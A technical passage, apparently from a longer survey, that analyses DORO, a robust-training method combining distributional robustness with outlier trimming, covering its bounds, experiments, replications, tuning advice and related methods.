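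| Loss | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 10% | 33% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| 2.4 | 10% | 33% | 37% | 11% | 83% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 33% | 37% | 7% | 17% |
| 1.6 | 10% | 0% | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| Each of the other six | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Resulting risk | 1.70 | 4.47 | 2.04 | 7.57 | 2.33 |

Dropping one example changes χ²-DRO the most, because that example had nearly four fifths of the weight. But χ²-DORO still gives 83% of the weight to a single example, the one with the next-highest loss. If that example is also an outlier, it dominates the gradient step.

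The table shows the weights from the exact solution. In the fourth step of the algorithm, the example with a loss of 1.6 is at the threshold. If the search returns an η\* slightly below 1.6, the example gets a weight of 37% instead of 26%. If η\* is slightly above 1.6, its weight is zero. In large batches, a single example at the threshold matters much less.

Now suppose that the loss of 9.0 belongs to a correctly labelled photograph of a blond man, which the network confidently classifies as not blond. DORO drops this photograph just as it would drop a mislabelled one, because the loss is the same. The photograph gets no weight, whereas ERM would give it 10%. Its loss can then fall only if training on other examples happens to reduce it.

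The DORO risk can exclude a whole group if the group's share of the data is smaller than ε. If the blond men in CelebA (0.85% of the data) had the highest losses, the DORO risk would exclude all of them with ε = 0.01 and 59% of them with ε = 0.005.

### Rounding and batch size

Because the algorithm rounds εn down, the same ε can have different effects at different batch sizes. With ε = 0.005, the algorithm drops two examples from a batch of 400. In a batch of 128, εn is 0.64, so it drops none and DORO becomes ordinary DRO. Zhai and colleagues used batches of 400 on CelebA and 128 on their other two datasets.

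DORO trims nothing from a batch with fewer than 1/ε examples, which is 200 for ε = 0.005. With ε = 0.01, it trims one example from a batch of 128, or 0.78%. When several processors share a batch and each trims its own part, this minimum applies to each part. Splitting a batch of 400 equally between four processors would leave 100 examples each, so nothing would be trimmed at ε = 0.005.

### How close DORO gets to the clean optimum

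Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest DORO risk on the contaminated distribution. Zhai and colleagues bound how much worse its DRO risk on the clean distribution can be than the best possible. They assume that the loss is non-negative and that σ_2k = (E_P[ℓ(θ̂; Z)^2k])^(1/2k) is finite for some k ≥ 1, which limits how often very high losses occur in the clean data. For k = 1, σ_2k is the root mean square loss, written σ below. For CVaR, their proof gives

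CVaR_α(θ̂; P) − inf_θ CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ (2k/(2k − 1)) (σ_2k/α) (ε/(1 − ε))^(1 − 1/2k)

The excess risk is therefore of order ε^(1 − 1/2k). For χ²-DRO it is of order ε^(1/2 − 1/2k), and k must be greater than 1.

With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.01^0.75 = 0.032 for CVaR and 0.01^0.25 = 0.32 for χ²-DRO. To bring the χ² factor down to 0.032, the share of outliers would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in a million.

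With constants included and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.42σ₄ for CVaR. For χ²-DRO, it is 1.9σ₄ with a radius of 4.5, which is the exact divergence of a 10% group from the full distribution, and 4.5σ₄ with the radius of 40.5 from *DORO*. The published proof omits a factor of 2 in one integral, so these χ² figures are 19% higher than the published constant would give, but the rate is the same.

The proof for CVaR has three steps. The first shows that any distribution P′ left after an allowed removal is close to the clean distribution P. P_train contains both (1 − ε)P and (1 − ε)P′. With ε = 0.01, each makes up 99% of P_train, so they overlap in at least 98% of it. In general, the total variation distance between P and P′, the share of probability on which they differ, is at most T = ε/(1 − ε).

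Next, the proof bounds how much a difference of T can change the average excess loss E[(ℓ − η)₊]. This average is the area under the curve P((ℓ − η)₊ > u) over u ≥ 0. Up to some level M, the two curves differ by at most T, which contributes at most TM. Beyond M, the moment assumption bounds the clean curve by (σ_2k/u)^2k, so its tail contributes at most σ_2k^2k/((2k − 1)M^(2k−1)). The sum is smallest at M = σ_2k T^(−1/2k), where it equals (2k/(2k − 1)) σ_2k T^(1 − 1/2k). Dividing by α, as in the dual formula for CVaR, gives the bound above, denoted Δ.

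The last step compares θ̂ with any other model θ:

CVaR_α(θ̂; P) ≤ CVaR_α,ε(θ̂; P_train) + Δ ≤ CVaR_α,ε(θ; P_train) + Δ ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P) + Δ

The middle inequality holds because θ̂ has the lowest DORO risk, and the last because P is an allowed choice of P′.

For χ²-DRO, squaring the excess losses gives the tail more weight, so the rate is slower. The best η can also be far below zero, where no single bound holds for the moments of ℓ − η. Zhai and colleagues treat this case separately. When η is that low, the risk on P′ is at least as high as the largest possible risk on P, so the required inequality holds automatically.

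### Why no method can do much better

A matching lower bound generalises the earlier example of two models, where it was impossible to tell from the training losses whether high-loss examples were errors or real people. Model A now has a loss of M on a share ε of the data and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of Δ′ on all of the data.

The moment assumption limits M to σ_2k ε^(−1/2k). At that limit, the clean CVaR of model A is εM/α = σ_2k ε^(1 − 1/2k)/α if the high-loss examples are real, and 0 if they are outliers. Let Δ′ be half the nonzero value. Then choosing A is a mistake of size Δ′ if the examples are real, and choosing B is a mistake of the same size if they are outliers. Every learner must choose between A and B without knowing which case it faces.

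For k = 2, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, M is 3.16σ₄ and the unavoidable error is 0.16σ₄. DORO's upper bound for CVaR is 0.42σ₄, so under these assumptions no method can have a guarantee more than about 2.7 times tighter. For χ²-DRO with a radius of 4.5, the same construction gives an unavoidable error of 0.49σ₄, compared with DORO's upper bound of 1.9σ₄. Improving on DORO's rates therefore requires further assumptions about the data or the groups.

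### The bound on worst-group risk

The result closest to DORO's purpose concerns the worst group itself. If every group has a share of at least α in the clean data and the root mean square loss is at most σ for all models, Zhai and colleagues prove that

max_g R_g(θ) ≤ max{ 3 CVaR_α,ε(θ; P_train), (3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

The same bound holds with the χ²-DORO risk in place of the CVaR-DORO risk. Zhai's thesis adds the condition that α is at most 1/e (about 37%), which removes the problem with the radius formula for large groups.

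The second term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. With ε = 0.005 and CelebA's true α of 0.0085, it is about 25σ. At α = 0.2 it is only about 1.1σ, but the bound then covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the data, which excludes blond men.

The 25σ bound is weak. If the root mean square loss is 0.5, the bound permits a mean loss of up to 12.5 on blond men, whereas a network that always assigns 50% probability to each class has a loss of only 0.69.

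25σ is larger than a bound that holds for any training method. The square of a group's mean loss cannot exceed the group's mean squared loss, which is at most σ²/α. Every group's risk is therefore at most σ/√α, or 10.8σ for blond men, so the theorem adds nothing at CelebA's true α and ε = 0.005.

An intermediate step of the proof gives a version that is always at least as tight:

max_g R_g(θ) ≤ CVaR_α,ε(θ; P_train) + (2σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

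For blond men the extra term is 16.7σ, still too high to be useful. The term falls below σ/√α only if α is greater than 4ε/(1 − ε), so with ε = 0.005 this version can help only groups above 2% of the data. Assuming a bounded fourth moment helps slightly: the extra term for blond men is then 3.0σ₄, compared with 3.3σ₄ without any theorem. The guarantees are useful only when ε is well below α, as one would expect from a method that can drop a whole group when ε exceeds its share.

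The assumption that σ limits the loss of every model is also strong for neural networks. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a network that grows more confident during training can have very high losses on its mistakes.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorems describe the model with the lowest DORO risk, but they don't show that the algorithm finds it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding this model is generally difficult for neural networks, and Li and colleagues point out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee or bound on its running time.

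Simple models do not avoid this problem, because trimming can make a convex objective non-convex. For example, dropping the larger of the two squared losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² at each θ leaves an objective with minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a peak at 0 between them. Gradient descent ends at the minimum on the side of the peak where it starts. Untrimmed DRO on the same two losses is convex and has its only minimum at 0.

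The theory also trims the whole distribution, whereas the algorithm trims each batch. If 1% of the examples are outliers, a batch of 400 contains four on average, but with ε = 0.01 the algorithm drops exactly four examples from every batch. About 37% of batches contain more than four outliers, so at least one stays in even if outliers always have the highest losses. About 43% contain fewer than four, so the algorithm drops at least one clean example. The bounds of Levy and colleagues on the bias of small batches apply to DRO without trimming.

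Outliers do not always have the highest losses, as Li and colleagues show with a simple task. The model is a single point, and its loss on an example is the squared distance from that point to the example, so the best model is the mean of the clean data. They set α = 1, which leaves only the trimming. The clean examples follow a standard normal distribution around the origin in d dimensions, and the outliers all lie at one point at distance √d. In high dimensions, nearly all clean examples are also about √d from the origin, each in its own direction, so distance from the origin does not distinguish them from the outliers.

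With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the outliers are 100 units from the origin and pull the mean of the contaminated data 1 unit towards them. Relative to this mean, each outlier has a loss of 99² = 9,801. The clean examples' losses average about 10,001, with a standard deviation of 141, so about 92% of clean examples have a higher loss than the outliers. Trimming therefore removes only clean examples, and the next estimate of the mean moves slightly closer to the outliers, to 1.01 units from the origin.

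With these numbers, the DORO risk itself is lowest at about 1.01, so a perfect optimiser would give the same answer. Li and colleagues present the result as a failure of the algorithm, but the weakness is that DORO selects examples by their loss alone. The variance of the data is about 100 in the direction of the outliers and 1 in every other direction, so a method that compares directions could find the outliers easily.

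The example is consistent with DORO's theorem only because the theorem allows so much error. The root mean square loss is about 10,000, so the bound allows an excess loss of about 2,000, while the actual excess is about 1. By the usual standards of robust statistics, the error should not grow with the number of dimensions d, but here it is proportional to √d.

Li and colleagues also object that DORO makes assumptions about the losses, whereas robust statistics usually makes them about the data. In the task above, a bounded second moment of the loss corresponds to a bounded fourth moment of the data. DORO's theorem then implies an error of order ε^(1/4) in the estimated mean, while existing estimators achieve ε^(3/4). For ε = 0.01, these factors are 0.32 and 0.032. The lower bound does not rule out the better rate, because it allows models with arbitrary losses instead of squared distances.

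Finally, DORO's theorems concern whole distributions, not finite training sets. Once a large network has memorised a mislabelled photograph, the photograph's loss is low and trimming no longer removes it. DORO therefore probably needs early stopping or strong regularisation, as Group DRO often does, so that mislabelled examples still have high losses when the algorithm sorts the batch.

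## What DORO gained in experiments, and how to set α and ε

Zhai and colleagues compared DORO with ERM and ordinary DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments-WILDS. They saved each network after every epoch (five times per epoch on CivilComments) and tested the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. This method, called oracle selection, gives every method the benefit of early stopping. They also ran a grid search for the α and ε with the best worst-group accuracy.

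| Dataset | Network | Batch size | Epochs | Runs | CVaR-DORO settings | χ²-DORO settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Two-layer network | 128 | 300 | 10 | α = 0.5, ε = 0.2 | α = 0.5, ε = 0.2 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 400 | 30 | 10 | α = 0.2, ε = 0.005 | α = 0.25, ε = 0.01 |
| CivilComments | BERT-base | 128 | 5 | 5 | α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | α = 0.2, ε = 0.01 |

### Accuracy

The next table gives mean test accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the worst group. For CelebA, it uses Zhai and colleagues' 16 overlapping groups.

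| Method | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, worst | CelebA, average | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 82.8 | 89.1 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 | 83.9 | 90.1 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 | 82.2 | 90.1 |

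DORO has a higher worst-group accuracy than the matching DRO method in all six comparisons, but only some of the gains are larger than the random variation between runs. If the runs are independent, the intervals combine as follows:

| Gain in worst-group accuracy | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DORO over CVaR | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 5.7 ± 3.9 | 4.1 ± 4.9 |
| χ²-DORO over χ²-DRO | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 3.7 | 1.6 ± 2.9 |

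The two gains on CivilComments and the χ² gain on CelebA are not distinguishable from zero. The COMPAS gains are clear but small, and mostly bring DRO back to the level of ERM. χ²-DORO leads ERM there by 0.4 points, which is at most nine people in a test set of about 2,160 records. Zhai and colleagues also appear to have used the same records for validation and testing, which would favour the methods with more settings to tune.

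The remaining gain is CVaR-DORO's 5.7 points on CelebA, which corresponds to about ten of the 180 test photographs of blond men. The interval does not account for chance variation in which photographs are in the test set. DORO also had an advantage in the grid search. It is the same as ordinary DRO when ε = 0, so trying several values of ε as well gives it more chances of a high score by luck.

Average accuracy improved more. CVaR lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 12.2 points compared with ERM, and CVaR-DORO recovered 10.1 of them. However, χ²-DORO's average was 1.7 points lower than χ²-DRO's. This drop is within the random variation, but it doesn't fit Zhai and colleagues' summary that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy.

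The methods in the table use different values of α. At the same α of 0.2, CVaR reached 49.9% on the worst CelebA group and CVaR-DORO reached 72.2%. This 22-point gain is surprisingly large, because DORO drops only two photographs from each batch of 400, and CVaR averages the 80 highest losses. For χ²-DRO at the same α, dropping two photographs per batch raised worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 65.4%, which is within the random variation.

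### Stability during training

The evidence that DORO steadies training is stronger. On CelebA, with ε = 0.01 and the same α as DRO, DORO cut the epoch-to-epoch standard deviation of average accuracy from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 points for χ²-DRO. Both reductions are well outside the confidence intervals.

Worst-group accuracy also became steadier from epoch to epoch, but its standard deviation was still 16.8 points for CVaR-DORO and 13.0 for χ²-DORO, compared with 8.6 for ERM. Accuracy on blond men can therefore differ greatly between neighbouring epochs, so DORO's scores depend heavily on picking a good one. When Zhai and colleagues chose the epoch without group labels, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy fell to 45% or less.

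### Why the best α is far above the true one

Zhai and colleagues then varied α on CelebA with ε fixed at 0.01. Both DORO methods had their highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25 and did worse at 0.3. The best α was about 30 times the smallest group's true share, which is 0.0085. They do not explain this gap, which could have several causes.

A very small α makes the gradient extremely noisy unless the batch is large. With α = 0.0085 and a batch of 400, CVaR-DORO would drop four examples and then train on only the next three or four.

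A second cause is that most of the examples with the highest losses are not blond men. The ERM network misclassifies about 5% of all photographs, but misclassified blond men make up only about 0.4% of the data, or roughly one error in twelve. A very small α could miss most of them.

A small α can also push all predictions towards 50%, as in the COMPAS calculation, because errors then make up more than half of the examples that CVaR averages. With an error rate of 5%, this starts to happen when α is about 0.1. The CelebA results fit this rough calculation, as CVaR had an average accuracy of 82.8% at α = 0.1 but 95.5% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.2, its worst-group accuracy was also close to ERM's, so the larger α removed most of the protection that plain CVaR provided.

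For the χ² methods, part of the gap comes from the large radius in *DORO*, which covers every group with a share of at least

1 / (1 + (1/α − 1)²)

At α = 0.25 this is 10%, and at α = 0.2 it is 5.9%, still far above the 0.85% of blond men.

A large α weakens the guarantee for small groups. On clean data with non-negative losses, the total loss of a group with share p cannot exceed the total loss of the worst α share, provided p is at most α. This gives

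R_g(θ) ≤ (α/p) CVaR_α(θ)

For blond men and α = 0.2, the factor α/p is 23.5, so the theory does little to explain DORO's good experimental results on this group.

### What the best ε means

In a second sweep, Zhai and colleagues fixed α at 0.2 and raised ε from 0 to 0.025. Average accuracy fell slightly, while worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. Both DORO methods did best at ε = 0.005. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA's examples are outliers and that the best ε is close to the true share of outliers.

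Another possible explanation is the size of the smallest group. Once ε exceeds 0.0085, DORO could exclude every blond man, so worst-group accuracy might peak below that value even if the true share of outliers were higher.

On COMPAS, trimming could have helped even if the dropped records are correct. The best ε was 0.2, and dropping the 20% of records with the highest losses, much like the earlier removal of 1,000 records, can leave too few errors for CVaR to push predictions towards 50%. The best ε therefore may not mean that one record in five is an outlier.

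Choosing this share was a problem before DORO. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) proposed averaging a consecutive range of the sorted losses, such as the eleventh to the hundredth highest, as CVaR-DORO does within a batch. Its loss can completely remove the influence of outliers if their share is known and they have the highest losses, but neither condition is certain in practice.

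### The risk of trimming a minority

The main danger is that DORO drops the group it should protect. At the CivilComments setting of ε = 0.01, DORO nominally removes 2,690 of the 269,038 training comments. Three of the 16 groups are smaller than that: toxic comments that mention other religions (1,003), LGBTQ people (2,265) or Christians (2,446).

The actual algorithm removes somewhat less, because it rounds down to one comment per batch of 128, or about 2,100 per epoch. Only the group for other religions has fewer comments than this. If those comments always had the highest losses, DORO would drop about 80% of their appearances in training. DORO would keep the other 20% because some batches contain more than one of them.

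The same calculation for blond men in CelebA, with batches of 400, gives 53% at ε = 0.005 and 86% at ε = 0.01.

These are worst cases, and Zhai and colleagues do not report which groups the dropped examples came from. Worst-group accuracy did not collapse on CivilComments, where it was higher with DORO than with DRO, though not by a clear margin. On CelebA, it fell once ε exceeded 0.005. Dropping too many blond men would have this effect, but so would dropping other informative examples. Counting the dropped examples by group would settle the question, and takes almost no work when group labels exist.

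### Later tests of DORO

In *UMIX*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2022) re-implemented DRO and DORO as baselines for their own method. They used ResNet50 for images and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for comments. They tuned every re-implemented method on validation data, used oracle selection, and averaged three runs. Their CelebA groups are the four combinations of sex and hair colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

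| Dataset | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | 76.9 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 75.6 |
| CivilComments | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 63.8 |

DORO is ahead in two comparisons and behind in four, and the mean difference is close to zero. CVaR-DORO's gain on CelebA, the clearest in the original experiments, does not appear. The results for average accuracy agree better with the original ones. DORO raised it in five of the six comparisons, including by 2.8 points for CVaR on CelebA.

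The networks and the CelebA groups differ, so this is not an exact replication. Han and colleagues list batch sizes only for their own method, 128 on CelebA and 64 on Waterbirds. If they used the same sizes for DORO, an ε of 0.005 would have trimmed nothing on either dataset. On Waterbirds, the least DORO could have trimmed was one image in 64, or 1.6%, more than the smallest group's share of 1.2%.

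A much larger comparison covers tabular data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets, with four non-overlapping groups in each. They report the best worst-group accuracy that each method reached in any configuration. CVaR-DORO has scores for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | ERM network | LightGBM |
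|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 58.2 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Adult | 71.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| Communities and Crime | 80.3 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| COMPAS | 60.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| German Credit | 76.2 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 84.2 |

CVaR-DORO beats CVaR on all five datasets, by more than 20 points on ACS Income, a dataset for predicting income from US census data. But on the two income datasets and COMPAS, it is level with or slightly below an ordinary network trained with ERM. It beats the ERM network only on Communities and Crime and on German Credit, whose test sets have about 200 and 100 examples respectively. LightGBM, a decision-tree method with no robustness objective, matches or beats CVaR-DORO on all five.

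The gap between CVaR and CVaR-DORO may have causes other than trimming. Gardner and colleagues used different code for the two methods, Levy and colleagues' for DRO and Zhai and colleagues' for DORO. They also tried over four times as many settings for DORO (12,150 against 2,835), and reporting the best score across all settings favours the larger search. One of their five values of ε was 0.001, which drops no examples from their batches of 128, so some of the "DORO" runs were really DRO. Their appendix states that they ran no DORO sweeps on Adult and the ACS datasets because of the compute required, yet their results include DORO scores for Adult and ACS Income, and it is unclear how they obtained them.

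Both later studies suggest that DORO can recover some of the average accuracy that DRO loses, but neither gives good evidence that trimming itself raises worst-group accuracy on large datasets.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines these results with the algorithm's arithmetic. It assumes that a validation set with group labels is available.

1. **Train an ERM model first.** Record its error rate and how much its average accuracy varies between epochs. Both numbers help in choosing and judging the DORO settings.
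2. **Estimate the share of outliers** by checking a random sample of labels by hand. Try ε = 0, the estimate, and one value on either side of it. Without an estimate, 0.005 is a reasonable start. Keep ε below half the share of the smallest group that matters. If the estimated share of outliers is higher than this limit, correct the labels instead of trimming more.
3. **Choose a batch size of at least 2/ε**, so that DORO drops at least two examples, and make εn a whole number. For ε = 0.005, this means batches of 400, 600 or 800. If such a batch does not fit in memory, compute the losses in smaller pieces without gradients, sort them together, and then train on the kept examples. With several processors, combine their losses before sorting.
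4. **Try α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.** For CVaR-DORO, α should be more than twice the error rate that remains after trimming. An ERM error rate of 5% and an ε of 0.005 give a minimum of about 0.09. For χ²-DORO, use the formula above to see which group sizes α really covers.
5. **Plot four quantities after every epoch:** average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, the DORO objective, and the share of each group's examples that DORO dropped. If the training set has no group labels, label a few hundred of the dropped examples and a random sample of the same size for comparison.

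The plots can then guide changes to the settings:

| What the plots or dropped examples show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy swings by several points, and many of the highest kept losses belong to wrong labels | ε is too low, or rounding has reduced the trim to zero | Check the number dropped per batch, then raise ε |
| Average accuracy swings, but the highest kept losses belong to correct labels | α or the batch size is too small | Raise α or use larger batches |
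| A two-class CVaR-DORO loss settles near 0.69 | The network is predicting close to 50% for many examples | Raise α |
| DORO drops more than half of a small group's examples, and most have correct labels | ε is too high for that group | Lower ε |
| Both average and worst-group accuracy fall as ε rises | ε is too high | Return to the last value before the fall |
| Results are almost the same as with ERM | α is too high | Lower α |

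Worst-group accuracy from a single run is too noisy for choosing between close settings, so the best few need repeating with at least five random seeds. A fair comparison gives ERM and ordinary DRO the same number of settings and seeds, and uses the test set only once, after all choices are final. If DORO with the chosen ε does no better than with ε = 0 under these conditions, trimming has not helped on that dataset.

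## Other ways to combine distributional and outlier robustness

Several other methods guard against both outliers and distribution shift, but they differ in when they assume the outliers arise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contamination before training, such as wrong labels in the training set, from changes after training, when the model is used on new data. Contamination has already happened, so a learner can try to undo it by looking for the most favourable distribution the clean data might have had. Many estimators from robust statistics are optimistic versions of DRO in this way, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Later changes come after the model is fixed, so the learner prepares for the least favourable distribution. DORO combines both approaches by taking the highest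 risk over possible shifts for each way of removing outliers, and then the lowest of these risks.

The timing greatly affects the objective. Take the earlier batch of ten losses, with a mean of 1.70 and a highest loss of 9.0, and suppose that 10% of the data is contaminated. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* gives the formulas for the last three rows.

| What happens to 10% of the data | Objective | Value | Weight of the highest loss |
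|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contain outliers with the highest losses | Mean of the nine lowest losses | 0.89 | 0% |
| Nothing | Mean | 1.70 | 10% |
| The easiest examples are missing at deployment | Mean of the nine highest losses (CVaR at 0.9) | 1.88 | 11% |
| Arbitrary examples, no worse than the worst in training, appear at deployment | 0.9 × mean + 0.1 × maximum | 2.43 | 19% |
| Both deployment changes are possible | 0.9 × CVaR + 0.1 × maximum | 2.59 | 20% |

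The first and third rows use the same set of distributions, those left after removing 10% of the data. DORO takes the minimum over this set, while CVaR takes the maximum. A method designed for deployment contamination therefore gives extra weight to the same examples that DORO drops.

### Trimming before training and tilted losses

DORO's design follows iterative trimming, which Shen and Sanghavi (2019) proposed in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. The procedure repeats three steps:

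1. Compute the current model's loss on every training example.
2. Keep a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest losses.
3. Retrain on the kept examples, then return to the full dataset for the next selection.

It relies on networks usually fitting clean examples sooner than mislabelled ones, so that the losses of the two groups differ early in training. Shen and Sanghavi prove that the procedure recovers the true parameters of generalised linear models under standard statistical assumptions. They also tested it on deep image classifiers trained with wrong labels or planted "backdoor" examples, and on deep image generators whose training sets contained unrelated pictures.

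Iterative trimming has no uncertainty set because its goal is a low average loss on the clean data. To also protect against subpopulation shift, a user can run DRO on the examples that remain after trimming. Small groups are at greater risk than with DORO if the user trims more examples. For instance, removing 5% of CelebA discards 8,139 images, almost six times the number of blond men.

Tilted losses change the weights smoothly instead of dropping examples. Tian Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) proposed them for machine learning in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, or TERM. With a tilt t, the objective is

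R_t(θ) = (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ_i exp(t ℓ_i(θ))]

and each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to exp(t ℓ_i). A positive t emphasises high losses, a negative t suppresses them, and the objective approaches the ordinary mean as t goes to zero. For positive t, it equals a DRO objective that subtracts (1/t) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expected loss instead of setting a fixed radius.

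A single tilt cannot both protect a minority and suppress outliers, so TERM also allows tilting at two levels. A negative tilt τ within each group reduces the influence of outliers, and a positive tilt t between groups then gives more weight to groups whose loss remains high.

Suppose group A has four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9.0, while all four examples in group B have a loss of 2.0. The ordinary means are 2.48 for A and 2.0 for B, so Group DRO would concentrate on A because of one example. With a tilt of τ = −1 within each group, A's loss becomes 0.58 and B's stays at 2.0. A tilt of t = 1 between the groups then gives B about four times as much weight as A.

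This approach needs group labels, and most examples in each recorded group must be clean. In Waterbirds with 10% of the labels flipped, most examples in the smallest recorded group are mislabelled, so a negative tilt within that group favours a model that fits the errors.

The TERM experiments with convolutional networks used one level of tilting. The experiment on the combined problem used logistic regression to predict where an HIV enzyme cuts proteins, with up to 20 common examples for each rare one and 30% of the labels reshuffled. TERM has convergence results for its solvers but no bound on worst-group risk under contamination.

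### Wasserstein DRO: moving the data points

All distributions in a CVaR or χ² uncertainty set consist of the training examples with new weights. They contain no new photographs, not even a slightly darker copy of an old one. Wasserstein DRO uses a set that does, because it measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another:

W_p(P, Q) = (inf E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p)

The infimum runs over all ways of pairing points X from P with points Y from Q. For p = 1 the distance is the smallest possible average movement, so moving a tenth of the data by 2 units gives an average movement of 0.2. Wasserstein DRO minimises the worst expected loss over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ r.

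For linear models, the worst case often has a simple formula. If inputs can move but labels stay fixed, then for losses such as the logistic loss

sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W_1(P, Q) ≤ r } = E_P[ℓ] + rζ‖w‖

where w is the weight vector, ζ is the steepest slope of the loss, and ‖w‖ uses the norm dual to the one that measures movement. Moving an input by a distance s changes w · x by at most ‖w‖s and the loss by at most ζ‖w‖s, and the average movement is at most r. The logistic loss gets arbitrarily close to this limit if a tiny share of the data moves very far in the wrong direction.

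Wasserstein DRO for these models is therefore ERM with a penalty on the size of the model's weights. It does not emphasise groups on which the model performs badly. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a related penalty on ERM lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Covering subpopulation shift would also require a large radius r, because raising a group from 1% to 10% of the data moves 9% of the probability over the distance D between the group and the rest. A radius of r = 0.09D would also allow distributions in which every input has moved by 0.09D.

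Outliers cause a different problem because they force the radius to be large. If 1% of the training data lie 1,000 units from the clean distribution, they add about 10 to the Wasserstein distance. The radius must then be at least about 10 to include the clean distribution, which also lets every clean point move by 10 units.

### Removing outliers from the distance

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, solve this by leaving out the most expensive part of the transport. Their distance is

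W_p^ε(P_train, Q) = inf { W_p(P′, Q) : TV(P′, P_train) ≤ ε }

where TV is the total variation distance. Up to a share ε of the training data can be arbitrary, and the rest may have moved by r. The uncertainty set contains every Q with W_p^ε(P_train, Q) ≤ r that also satisfies a limit on the spread of the clean data. Without such a limit, Q could keep the outliers.

To compute the worst case, Nietert and colleagues first estimate the centre of the clean data, z₀, by trimming extreme values in each coordinate. They then require E_Q‖Z − z₀‖² ≤ σ² and obtain the dual formula

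inf over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂r^p + CVaR_(1−ε)( sup_z [ℓ(θ; z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − Z‖^p] ) }

The λ₂ term penalises moving a training example Z to z, and the λ₁ term penalises distance from the centre. CVaR then averages the highest 1 − ε share of the adjusted losses and drops the lowest, whereas DORO drops the highest raw losses. Distant outliers can have some of the lowest adjusted losses because the distance penalty outweighs their raw loss. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data, the problem becomes a convex program that standard solvers can handle.

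The guarantee concerns average risk on the clean distribution. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and p = 1, the excess risk is at most of order

L(r + √(dε))

where d is the dimension of the data and L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss, its largest change per unit of distance. No method can improve on this order in general. With 2,048 features and ε = 0.01, √(dε) is about 4.5. If the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the features, a refined version replaces d by k, and k = 1 gives 0.1.

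In the general analysis, the radius r must also cover the distance between the clean distribution and a finite sample from it. This distance shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n data points in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. Nietert and colleagues show that a smaller radius is enough for some well-behaved problems.

Li and colleagues argue that this method suits outliers at deployment better than outliers in training. They show that as r goes to zero, its objective becomes a variant of CVaR, which emphasises high losses even when there is no shift. However, their statement of the problem omits the limit on spread that the guarantee above depends on. With that limit, the excess risk stays bounded at r = 0 however extreme the training outliers are. Their objection is stronger for outliers close to the clean data, because the limit does not exclude them.

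The main experiments use linear regression with up to 100 examples, 10% of them outliers. The method had low excess risk whenever the assumed outlier share ε was at least the true share.

### A softer version based on unbalanced transport

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, avoid fixing the share of outliers. Their distance allows the training distribution to be reweighted at a price before its points move:

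UW(Q‖P_train) = inf over P̄ of { W_1(Q, P̄) + γ KL(P̄‖P_train) }

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and γ controls the penalty for reweighting points. This penalty doesn't depend on where a point lies, so removing a few distant outliers incurs only a small penalty. But the set still contains distributions close to the contaminated data. To penalise these, Wang and colleagues subtract from the loss a function h that is large wherever the user expects outliers, such as the squared distance from an estimate of the clean mean.

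They replace the fixed radius by a penalty λ, which leads to the objective

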